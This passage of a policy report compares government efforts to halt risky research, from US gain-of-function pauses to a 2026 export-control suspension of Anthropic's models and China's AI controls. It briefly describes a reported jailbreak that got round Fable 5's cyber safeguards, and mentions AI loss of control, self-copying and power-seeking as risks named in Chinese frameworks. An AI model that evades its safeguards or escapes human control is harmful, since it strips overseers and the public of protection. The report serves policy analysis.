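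The U.S. Government (2014) announced on 17 October that it would provide no new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more contagious through the air. It did not prohibit the experiments, so researchers with other funding could continue, though officials encouraged them to stop as well. In a November FAQ, the U.S. Government (2014) said that work under federal contracts had stopped, while scientists with existing grants were subject only to a voluntary pause.

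The NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might cover and asked their lead scientists to check whether it did. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports that Francis Collins, then the NIH director, later said the pause had affected 21 projects, 10 of which received exceptions over the following years. The head of a funding agency could exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Because almost half of the projects received exceptions, either the pause had initially stopped some urgent work or the agencies applied that standard generously.

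Scientists objected almost at once. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher, told the government's biosecurity advisers that her stop-work order covered monitoring of circulating flu viruses, WFDD reported. The government had said that the pause was not meant to affect such monitoring. Matthew Frieman, who studied MERS, said it was potentially the worst time for a pause because a dozen new cases had just appeared.

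Officials planned to finish a review and adopt a new policy in less than a year, but the pause lasted 38 months. As with Japan's reactors, the pause went on longer because officials moved slowly.

The review also showed how hard it is to find neutral experts. The government had hired Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, to compare the risks and benefits, and the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity considered its findings in January 2016. According to the board's minutes (NSABB, 2016), Gryphon concluded that a modified flu strain would pose a greater pandemic risk than any known natural strain if it spread like a pandemic virus and killed at least 5% of patients. But there was too little data on how often laboratory accidents happen to estimate how likely such a pandemic was.

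Tom Inglesby, a health-security expert at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, told the board that Gryphon had overstated the benefits by relying mainly on the opinions of the research's supporters. Gryphon confirmed that everyone it interviewed did both gain-of-function work and safer alternatives, and it had little success reaching scientists who used only the alternatives. Ron Fouchier, whose Dutch laboratory had carried out one of the ferret experiments, thought Gryphon had exaggerated the risk by ignoring laboratories' extra safety measures. A regulator deciding whether to allow a large AI training run would have a similar problem, since the developer would know most about the likely benefits and would also want permission.

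The board's working group thought that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies needed additional oversight. In December 2017 the health department adopted a framework for reviewing proposals to create more dangerous versions of potential pandemic pathogens. The NIH lifted the pause on 19 December, according to its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the New York Times that critics complained the reviews were largely secret and did not cover projects without American government funding.

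### The 2025 order

The Biden administration issued a broader policy in 2024, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. A group of experts called it the world's clearest set of rules for this kind of science but urged Congress to extend it to research regardless of funding source, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. On 5 May, President Trump ordered a replacement. In the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), he told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China and other countries with inadequate oversight, and to suspend such research in the United States until the new policy, due within 120 days, was ready.

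The 2014 pause covered three types of virus, while the 2025 order covered any infectious agent or toxin. The order listed seven outcomes, such as resistance to treatment or the ability to infect new hosts. An experiment that was meant to produce one of these outcomes, or did produce one, counted as dangerous if it "could result in significant societal consequences". The order didn't define this phrase, so how much research it halted depended on who interpreted it.

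The NIH stopped accepting new applications for such research within two days. On 18 June it began ending the foreign projects and suspending the rest, and gave grant holders until 30 June to search their own work for anything the agency had missed. It would not consider requests for exceptions, according to NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025). By late July it had suspended more than 40 awards. At least 22 of them were for tuberculosis research, according to the Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on the disease. The NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension in a letter to the White House.

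Staff at the NIH's infectious-disease institute identified projects that might fall under the order, then removed those they judged not to be dangerous. In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the NIH called this assessment inappropriate and said Memoli had told staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause. The Treatment Action Group, citing the Washington Post, said Memoli had added to the list nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the agency's reviewers considered safe.

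The broad definition was likely to cover tuberculosis research because scientists studying drug resistance look for the genes responsible, sometimes by making resistant bacteria. Twelve of the suspended tuberculosis awards fell under the clause on resistance to treatment. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) wrote on behalf of 40 organisations that the stop-work orders covered experiments laboratories had done safely for more than 40 years. These groups had an interest in restoring the money, but the NIH's account confirms that its leaders had paused projects without first deciding whether they were dangerous.

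That is defensible for a short pause, since experts can sort the projects while the work is stopped, but it becomes more harmful when the pause is prolonged. Reason (2025) reported in September that the White House had missed its 120-day deadline. The White House published the policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

### Enforcement through 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. An independent board must review any proposal that might involve such research, and agencies can fund the proposal only if the board is satisfied that it does not. The board was due by mid-October 2026 and the agencies' guidance by mid-November. Universities and other institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies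 have issued their guidance and the reviews are in place.

In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director announced the policy as the first explicit prohibition on this research. But according to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such work by Americans would require new legislation. The 2025 order had set a 180-day deadline for a strategy on research without federal money and a draft law to fill any gaps in authority. The policy came out more than eight months after that deadline and left the matter to a working group.

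The definition is still disputed. The American Society for Microbiology objected that it could stop research needed to respond to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thought officials could apply the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

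A lack of specialists probably contributed to the delays. Former officials said the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security at the end of Biden's term, but at times under Trump nobody there worked solely on the subject (*Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A White House official replied that the administration was strengthening an inadequate policy and had been working on it for over a year. In Mann's terms, the president had enough despotic power to stop the grants within weeks, but the government had let some of its infrastructural power decline.

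### How far money reaches

The government can stop research quickly by withholding money because it needs no new law and rarely has to prove that an experiment is dangerous. Scientists must also describe their work before they receive funding, so officials can object before it begins. Chinese regulators had no comparable advance description of what each bitcoin miner or tutor planned to do.

The 2026 policy also uses federal grants to influence research that the government does not fund. An institution that receives federal life-science grants must report any dangerous gain-of-function research funded by others. If it breaks the rules, it can lose its current funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. A university could therefore lose far more than one project's funding, which gives its administrators a strong reason to monitor its scientists. The review board may also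 audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work is not dangerous.

Grant agreements must also make compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay. This wording refers to the False Claims Act, which lets a whistleblower sue a dishonest recipient on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. An employee who knows what is happening in a laboratory therefore has a reason to report violations and can take the case to an American court. These private lawsuits help the state enforce its rules.

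The policy largely doesn't apply to private companies that take no federal money. Officials can only encourage them to adopt similar controls and warn that refusing may count against them if they later apply for funding. The main exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates who may possess, use or transfer certain pathogens and toxins, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). Violations carry legal penalties regardless of who funds the work, but the program covers only the agents on its list.

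Foreign research is even harder to control. American grants had given the US government some influence over laboratories abroad, which it loses when it stops funding them. In 2016 Inglesby argued that ending the pause would set a precedent for other countries. A government may be able to influence scientists it neither funds nor governs only by setting an example.

### Chips in place of grants

Frontier AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers, so a government could not stop them by withholding research grants. It could threaten to cancel its contracts with them, but most developers could probably survive losing those contracts more easily than a research university could survive five years without federal life-science grants.

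Control over the supply of chips might substitute for control over funding, since developers need chips whoever finances them. A law could add to existing export controls by requiring a licence to possess or rent more than a certain amount of compute, just as the Select Agent Program requires laboratories to get permission to hold listed pathogens.

Chips would give the government less control over research than grants do. A developer can use chips for years after buying them, whereas a scientist's grant runs out. A ban on new sales would therefore slow the next generation of models more than training already under way, unless officials could also make cloud companies cut off chips that developers rent. Officials would also learn less from a chip order, which shows only how much computing a developer might do, than from a grant application that describes the experiment.

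Biosecurity officials have also had trouble controlling a physical input, the synthetic DNA that laboratories buy from commercial suppliers. The 2025 order called for a revised system for screening these purchases by August of that year, but a year later the government still had not published it. If officials wait for an AI emergency before designing a licensing system for compute, they may have to choose between a long delay and a crude ban.

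Defining the forbidden work would also be difficult. AI safety researchers sometimes train a model to deceive people to test ways of catching it, much as tuberculosis researchers make resistant bacteria to learn how to defeat them. A broad ban on building dangerous models could stop this work, but with a broad exemption for safety research, developers could call almost anything they wanted to do safety research.

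A voluntary pause like the one in 1974 would avoid some of these legal problems, and frontier AI developers, like the leading DNA laboratories then, are few enough to meet in one room. But an AI company that pauses may lose customers and investors, whereas a biologist who waited for the Asilomar conference risked losing credit for a discovery. The company can also profit from a breakthrough without publishing it, so journals and colleagues would have much less power over it than they had over biologists in the 1970s.

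## The US suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government used export law, rather than control over funding, to restrain Anthropic. Within hours, two of the company's newest models were unavailable to all customers worldwide. This is the most direct test so far of whether a market democracy can stop a frontier AI product.

### From launch to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Anthropic said Mythos 5 could find and exploit weaknesses in software better than all but the most skilled human experts, so it gave that version only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling preparation for a cyberattack. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no safeguards were good enough for a public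 release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). When the government heard of it, officials asked Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic refused, and the officials turned to export controls, one of them said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

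At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Both were off by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, an American think tank. Anthropic complied about as quickly as bitcoin mines did in the Xinjiang prefecture that gave them a same-day deadline to close.

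### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

The two sides described the jailbreak very differently. Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, compared the result to a working cyber weapon.

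Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The company gave the same tasks to other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same weaknesses. Amazon's report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a weakness, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce it.

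Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government did not publish evidence against it. The way the dispute ended also suggests that the problem was narrow, since the government lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also refused harmless coding requests more often. The timing may have another explanation, because the official who spoke to Axios wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. A delay could have served that purpose even if the jailbreak was minor.

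Amazon, a separate company, did not need Anthropic's permission to raise its warning, which reached a cabinet secretary within three days of the launch. By contrast, the designers' warning about Chernobyl's control rods did not reach the operators in more than two years. But somebody also has to judge how serious a reported danger is. Before the launch, American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped Anthropic probe Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government did not publicly explain why Amazon's finding outweighed those tests.

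### An export law for a model that stays at home

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs a licence to export something. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. The department had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

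Congress had therefore delegated power before the emergency, as it did before the car stop of 1942, but lawyers doubted that it had delegated this much. Under the export regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country (a "deemed export"). But Fable 5's users never receive its parameters. They send questions over the internet and get answers, while the model stays on a server. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software this way, without receiving its code, is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

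Mayer Brown also found no precedent for the order's geographical reach. The military-intelligence rule applies to particular countries, but Lutnick's order covered foreigners of every nationality, including citizens of American allies.

One possible reply from the government was that access might give away part of the technology, because foreign companies can train a model on another model's answers, a practice called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. If that risk does not make object code a deemed export, the risk of distillation is a poor reason to treat a model's answers as one.

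The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered another argument, that a model's instructions for a cyberattack might count as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use other controlled items. That could justify controlling dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, which was in dispute. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear.

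On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the statute's requirements for consulting other agencies and notifying the public, whether unrestricted models had the same capabilities, and who would decide when to restore access.

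### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a Californian legal software company, sued the government on 23 June. The company relied on Anthropic's models, and its development team included Canadians working in Canada. Legion argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. It also planned to seek an injunction to block enforcement while the case proceeded, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

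The government lifted the order a week later and Legion dropped the case, so the suit did not settle whether access to a model is an export. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of Legion's lawyers said that until policymakers set clear rules, every company building on American AI faces the threat of arbitrary disruption.

Anthropic did not join the suit. On the night of the order it published a detailed objection, which Alibaba never did after its 2021 fine, but it complied at once and began daily talks with the government. By late June it was telling reporters it was "grateful to the administration". It had good reasons to bargain. Investors had recently valued the company at $965 billion, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it relied on federal contracts, as Bove (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's AI models are back online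 after a two-week government standoff*. Open conflict with the administration could have damaged the share sale.

The right to sue did not delay this order, although it is supposed to be a major obstacle to an American slowdown. In Germany too, almost two years passed before a court ruled that the closure of Biblis A was illegal. A government can probably use a doubtful legal power for a few weeks without a judge stopping it. A halt lasting months would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge, because customers would have time to win an injunction and the company would have more reason to fight.

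### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5, and the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) described the oversight system as "built on the fly". Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the ban on Fable 5, although that model had stronger safeguards. The difference makes sense if officials cared mainly about who used the models, since they could vet a hundred institutions but not the public.

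The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and compute for joint research. It also agreed to work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry. The company said it was still working with officials on which other partners could have Mythos 5.

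### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process. In late June, two White House offices asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the administration would approve customers case by case, TechSpot reported. The limited release began on 26 June, and the public release followed on 9 July.

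| Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Public worldwide | Anthropic's chosen partners | Not released |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers | Not released |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Over 100 approved US institutions | Small approved group |
| 1–8 July | Public worldwide | Approved US institutions | Small approved group |

Officially, none of this restraint on OpenAI was compulsory. On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which opens with a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". He told agencies to set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before a wider release, Fortune (2026) reported. When news spread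 in July that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6, a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the executive order rules out mandatory licensing (*Scoop*, 2026).

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had argued the opposite in June, that developers now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model. The official was right about the text of the executive order, but Transformer described the developers' position more accurately. Anthropic had refused a request and received an order backed by criminal penalties. OpenAI got its request less than two weeks later and agreed, though it objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default", according to DW. Chinese regulators' informal instructions to the technology platforms worked in much the same way.

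### What the order did not stop

The episode hardly counts as a slowdown of frontier AI. Lutnick restricted access to two finished models for 18 days. The order did not stop Anthropic from training their successors or selling its older models, and competitors could carry on as before.

The order's effect on research was accidental. Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some who might have helped fix the problem that worried officials, lost access to the company's best models for two weeks. Rozenshtein warned that a lasting ban would make it very difficult for American developers to employ the foreign talent they depend on. Such a ban might therefore slow research considerably, but a government that wanted a slowdown would be unlikely to restrict access by nationality.

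The worldwide shutdown was also accidental. Lutnick had not barred Americans from using the models, and Anthropic cut Americans off only because it could not tell them apart from foreigners. If developers start checking nationality, a similar order will leave the models available to Americans in the United States.

The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as chips with serial numbers. The June shutdown suggests that a company's servers can also be a chokepoint, as long as the company has not published the model's parameters.

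Even this short interruption produced strong opposition. More than a hundred technology executives, from companies including Google and Adobe, wrote that the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was testing them, and European officials complained about depending on decisions in Washington. Rozenshtein thought the administration itself wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in American AI. Clearer evidence of danger might have softened some of this opposition, but a halt lasting years would also harm the critics far more.

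Anthropic said that applying the same standard to every frontier developer would essentially halt their new releases. The company meant this as a criticism, but it also indicates how powerful the letters could be. Only a few American companies build frontier models, and the department could use the same procedure to write to each of them. It would need a different legal tool to stop training, since a developer that trains a model in an American data centre with American staff exports nothing.

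### A fast lever and its possible abuse

The suspension shows that a market democracy can quickly stop a powerful AI company. One cabinet member did it with one letter, without a vote in Congress or a judge's approval. In Mann's terms, this was despotic power. Tsebelis's three veto players did not matter because the administration was using an existing law, though its use of that law was doubtful, and Congress would have had to pass a new one to stop it.

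But the power was aimed at foreign access more than at the danger itself, since an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign spy. Semafor wrote that officials had also worried that Mythos had gone to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. Export law suits a government that fears a rival will obtain a technology, but it is much less useful if the fear is that the technology will escape its developers' control, because the government would then have to restrain Americans as well.

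Officials might also have suspended the models to punish Anthropic for its public criticism. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to place similar controls on models with comparable abilities. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the supply-chain label was retaliation for Anthropic's criticism rather than a response to a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. A divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in September (Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*), and Anthropic asked it to reconsider.

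Those rulings concern the Pentagon's label, not the export order, and the evidence on whether the order was retaliation is mixed. The warning came from one of Anthropic's investors, and officials asked for a voluntary pause first. They also restrained OpenAI two weeks later. Anthropic's refusal may therefore explain most of the difference in how the government treated the two companies. Retaliation is still hard to rule out, because Lutnick gave no reason for singling out Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that the department could have ended the speculation by disclosing the threat it saw and the steps needed to remove it.

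Outside accountability quickly exposed the order to scrutiny, although it did not prevent the government from issuing it in secret and on uncertain legal grounds. Bloomberg published the letter within four days, legislators questioned its basis within six, and Anthropic released its own test results. A foreign government judging the American action therefore had much more information than it had in the Didi case.

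Anthropic did not object in principle to the government having such a power. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a law that would let officials block a dangerous model after an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to define the standards and process. Passing such a law would take far longer than writing a letter, but a halt based on published criteria would be more likely to survive in court for more than a few weeks.

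## China's control over its own AI developers

The American order against Anthropic depended on a doubtful reading of export law. China's government has broader powers over its AI developers and has used them often since 2023. It has told companies what their models may say to the public, whether foreigners may buy them, and which technology may leave the country. But none of these measures limits the size or capability of the models companies train in China.

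### What models may tell the public

Companies have to register generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering them to the public. They registered 64 in 2023 and 238 in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The agency checks how the models answer politically sensitive questions.

Officials nearly extended this control to training. Their first draft of the 2023 rules required all training data to comply with censorship and reflect "core socialist values". That would have delayed new models by months, according to *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted by The Star. Companies and scholars objected, and the final version covered only output the general public could see. A developer can therefore train a stronger model and use it in-house without submitting it for review.

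The review also depends on what companies disclose later. They have to keep officials informed as their technology changes, but a regulator who tested a chatbot for forbidden answers may not notice that an update has made it much better at finding weaknesses in software.

Chinese AI companies give way quickly when the government objects to a product. In December 2025, the government published draft rules that barred companies from designing chatbots to replace social interaction. The draft also required them to build emotional profiles of users so that they could intervene if someone seemed likely to self-harm. After the rules took effect in July 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew humanlike features, but they could continue training the underlying models.

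In May 2026, China's internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk. Of China's rules, they come closest to what people who fear runaway AI want, but they call for making agents safer, not for limiting their capabilities or delaying their release.

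The government has slowed at least one AI application that it favours. In March 2025 three university students died in a crash while using Xiaomi's assisted-driving system. Carmakers had expected approval that year for some autonomous driving systems and had started preparing for mass production, but regulators slowed the approvals. The leadership will evidently delay a strategic product after a visible accident, but a dangerous result in a laboratory test would produce no victims or public anger.

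### Owners, staff and exports

Other measures keep AI companies and their knowledge under Chinese control. In 2026, after barring Manus's executives from leaving the country, the government blocked the company's sale to Meta on national-security grounds (Wang, 2026, *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*). The government has also required AI start-ups to seek approval before accepting American investment.

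DeepSeek's success brought it similar attention from the state. Some of its staff reportedly surrendered their passports because they had information that the state might treat as secret, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Officials in Zhejiang, the company's home province, screened investors before they could meet its managers and told headhunters not to recruit its employees. Such restrictions cost companies foreign capital but keep skilled people working on Chinese models.

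By July 2026, Chinese officials had met large technology companies to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most capable models, including unreleased ones, according to press reports. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) cite these reports in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of that month's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that they had felt no pressure to stop publishing their models' parameters. Either they did not know about the plan, or officials disagreed about it, or it was narrower than the reports suggested.

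On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's export controls, 23 of them in AI. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. Companies could still export technologies on the restricted list if they followed the rules.

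AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers models that companies deploy overseas, but not foreigners' access to models through APIs. The American commerce secretary's June letter did almost the reverse by cutting off foreign users of models that stayed on Anthropic's servers. Under the Chinese draft, a company that could not export a model could still make it more powerful at home.

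### Why the party both fears and wants AI

China's leaders have voiced both sides of the regime-security incentive. In late January 2026, Xi Jinping told senior officials that AI was as transformative as the steam engine, electricity and the internet, but said China must not let it "spiral out of control". He called for early and decisive action to prevent problems.

Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026) reports that in September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime. Chen wrote that hostile forces were using AI and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply and on a large scale. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he also warned that foreign intelligence agencies were using AI to collect secrets, and that Chinese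 users were leaking sensitive data by entering it into foreign AI products.

Most of these dangers come from people who use AI against the state. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, similarly argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is that humans will use AI to tear society apart, not that AI agents will turn on them. That fear is a good reason for censorship and for limits on foreign models, but a much weaker reason to stop a training run.

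Some of Chen's fears are reasons for faster development. He wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, and he called for more research on AI chips and software. In a translation by Cowhig (2026), he describes AI as a new arena for rivalry among major powers. He calls innovation the driving force and security the "baseline requirement", which makes security a condition that development has to meet. He did not present it as a reason to stop.

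The state also wants AI for its own use. Wang points out that facial recognition and predictive policing make it harder for citizens to organise, including against the surveillance itself. Wang's separate article, *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (2026), cites an Australian think tank's finding that China uses language models in minority languages to watch and control ethnic minorities. Chen noted that algorithms increasingly determine how accurate military strikes are. A Carnegie researcher told the New York Times that the party's legitimacy depends on economic growth, so it does not want AI rules to scare away investment.

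These incentives mostly favour developing AI quickly while controlling how people use it. They would change if a model threatened the party's control, for example by disobeying orders inside a government system. If leaders believed this had happened, they might stop the developer at once, and they would have less reason than an elected government to worry about the developer's shareholders. Until then, Beijing's dismissal of American calls for a slowdown is consistent with its interests as its leaders describe them.

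### Champions, provinces and ministries

*A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, shows how poorly a standard plan for restraining AI fits the Chinese system. It would start with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful systems. Each country would license models above a certain size and ban AI that improves other AI. National regulators, protected from political interference, could stop training runs, revoke licences and, in extreme cases, dissolve companies.

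Chinese regulators have severe powers, but they are not protected from political pressure, and they answer to a leadership that also wants to win the AI race. A regulator under pressure from a ministry or a favoured company might first accept a late report, then a weak safety test, and eventually a training run above the limit.

The agencies also compete for influence. When officials softened the generative AI rules in 2023, the NDRC, China's economic planning agency, signed them second, after the internet regulator and ahead of five other bodies. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese officials treat the order of signatures as a sign of rank, which affects budgets and careers. The NDRC promoted assessments of how new regulations would affect the economy and business confidence, and a ban on large training runs would do badly in such an assessment.

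Local officials would have even less reason to enforce a ban. Their superiors judge them on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability, according to Graylin and colleagues, and a successful AI company helps with at least the first three. Cities offer start-ups office space, some computing resources and access to local leaders, and many want shares in return. Liaoning, a province better known for heavy industry, aims to have a 100-billion-yuan AI industry by 2027. Anhui already has a major AI company, iFlytek, which specializes in speech recognition.

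The central government has a financial interest too. Graylin writes that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and that its valuation rests partly on the expectation of state support. An official who stopped its training would reduce the value of a public investment.

Competition has reduced the number of companies a halt would have to cover. Exhibitors at the Shanghai conference showed more than 100 models in 2025 and far fewer a year later. But the surviving companies have stronger backers, and each would want proof that its rivals had stopped too. A company that obeyed while a competitor in another province kept training could lose its place among the leaders.

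China's regulation of nuclear power is a more realistic model for an AI treaty than an independent AI regulator. The nuclear safety authority works inside the party-led government, while the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out inspections under international agreements. An AI treaty could similarly require competent Chinese inspectors and outside checks without requiring regulatory independence, which China's political system does not allow. The Chinese inspectors would have to report directly to the central government, as the country's city air-quality monitors do.

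### Safety as a compliance task

Graylin found in Shanghai that Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of obeying the rules, not as research they would choose to do. Contacts close to the regulators said that in practice "safety" meant security and control of information. Misuse for chemical or biological weapons got little attention, and loss of control over AI was largely missing from the laboratories' priorities. Several developers said that American chip controls left them with less compute for safety tests, which may be true, but they also had an interest in getting more chips.

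The state could therefore have trouble noticing a danger even at companies it can easily command. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is perhaps the Chinese institution best able to test frontier models, but it also develops them and depends on government support. Graylin's co-author Paul Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand a company's model before release, or that a bad test result would automatically influence the regulator's decision.

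Pressure from outside the state is weak too. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69% of Chinese respondents said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. Wang warns against taking these answers as consent. Censors have removed articles in which writers asked the government to allow foreign AI tools or warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work. When Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticised mass surveillance and a proposed national digital identity system, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social media account.

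Despite the censorship, people can complain about AI scams and lost jobs, and a Chinese court recently ruled that AI taking over an employee's work was not legal grounds for a company to fire them. But the state has dismantled the independent unions, campaign groups and networks of lawyers that might turn such complaints into political pressure. That leaves a worried engineer with few outsiders to turn to, and Jack Ma's fall gives executives a reason to keep quiet.

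However, China's official safety documents treat loss of control more seriously than the laboratories seem to. A framework released under the internet regulator's guidance in September 2024 said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. The second version, released a year later, added that a sudden, unexpected leap in AI's intelligence could come before this. An expert commentary on the regulator's website linked the new text to threats to human survival. China's 2025 national emergency plan put AI incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics.

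Expert advice also appears to reach China's top leaders. Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI must "always remain under human control", and a leading safety researcher joked to Triolo that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me". Sixteen Chinese companies announced safety commitments around the time of DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, and a network of Chinese safety institutions formed soon afterwards. Triolo thinks China's safety community is now mature enough for foreign governments to take seriously.

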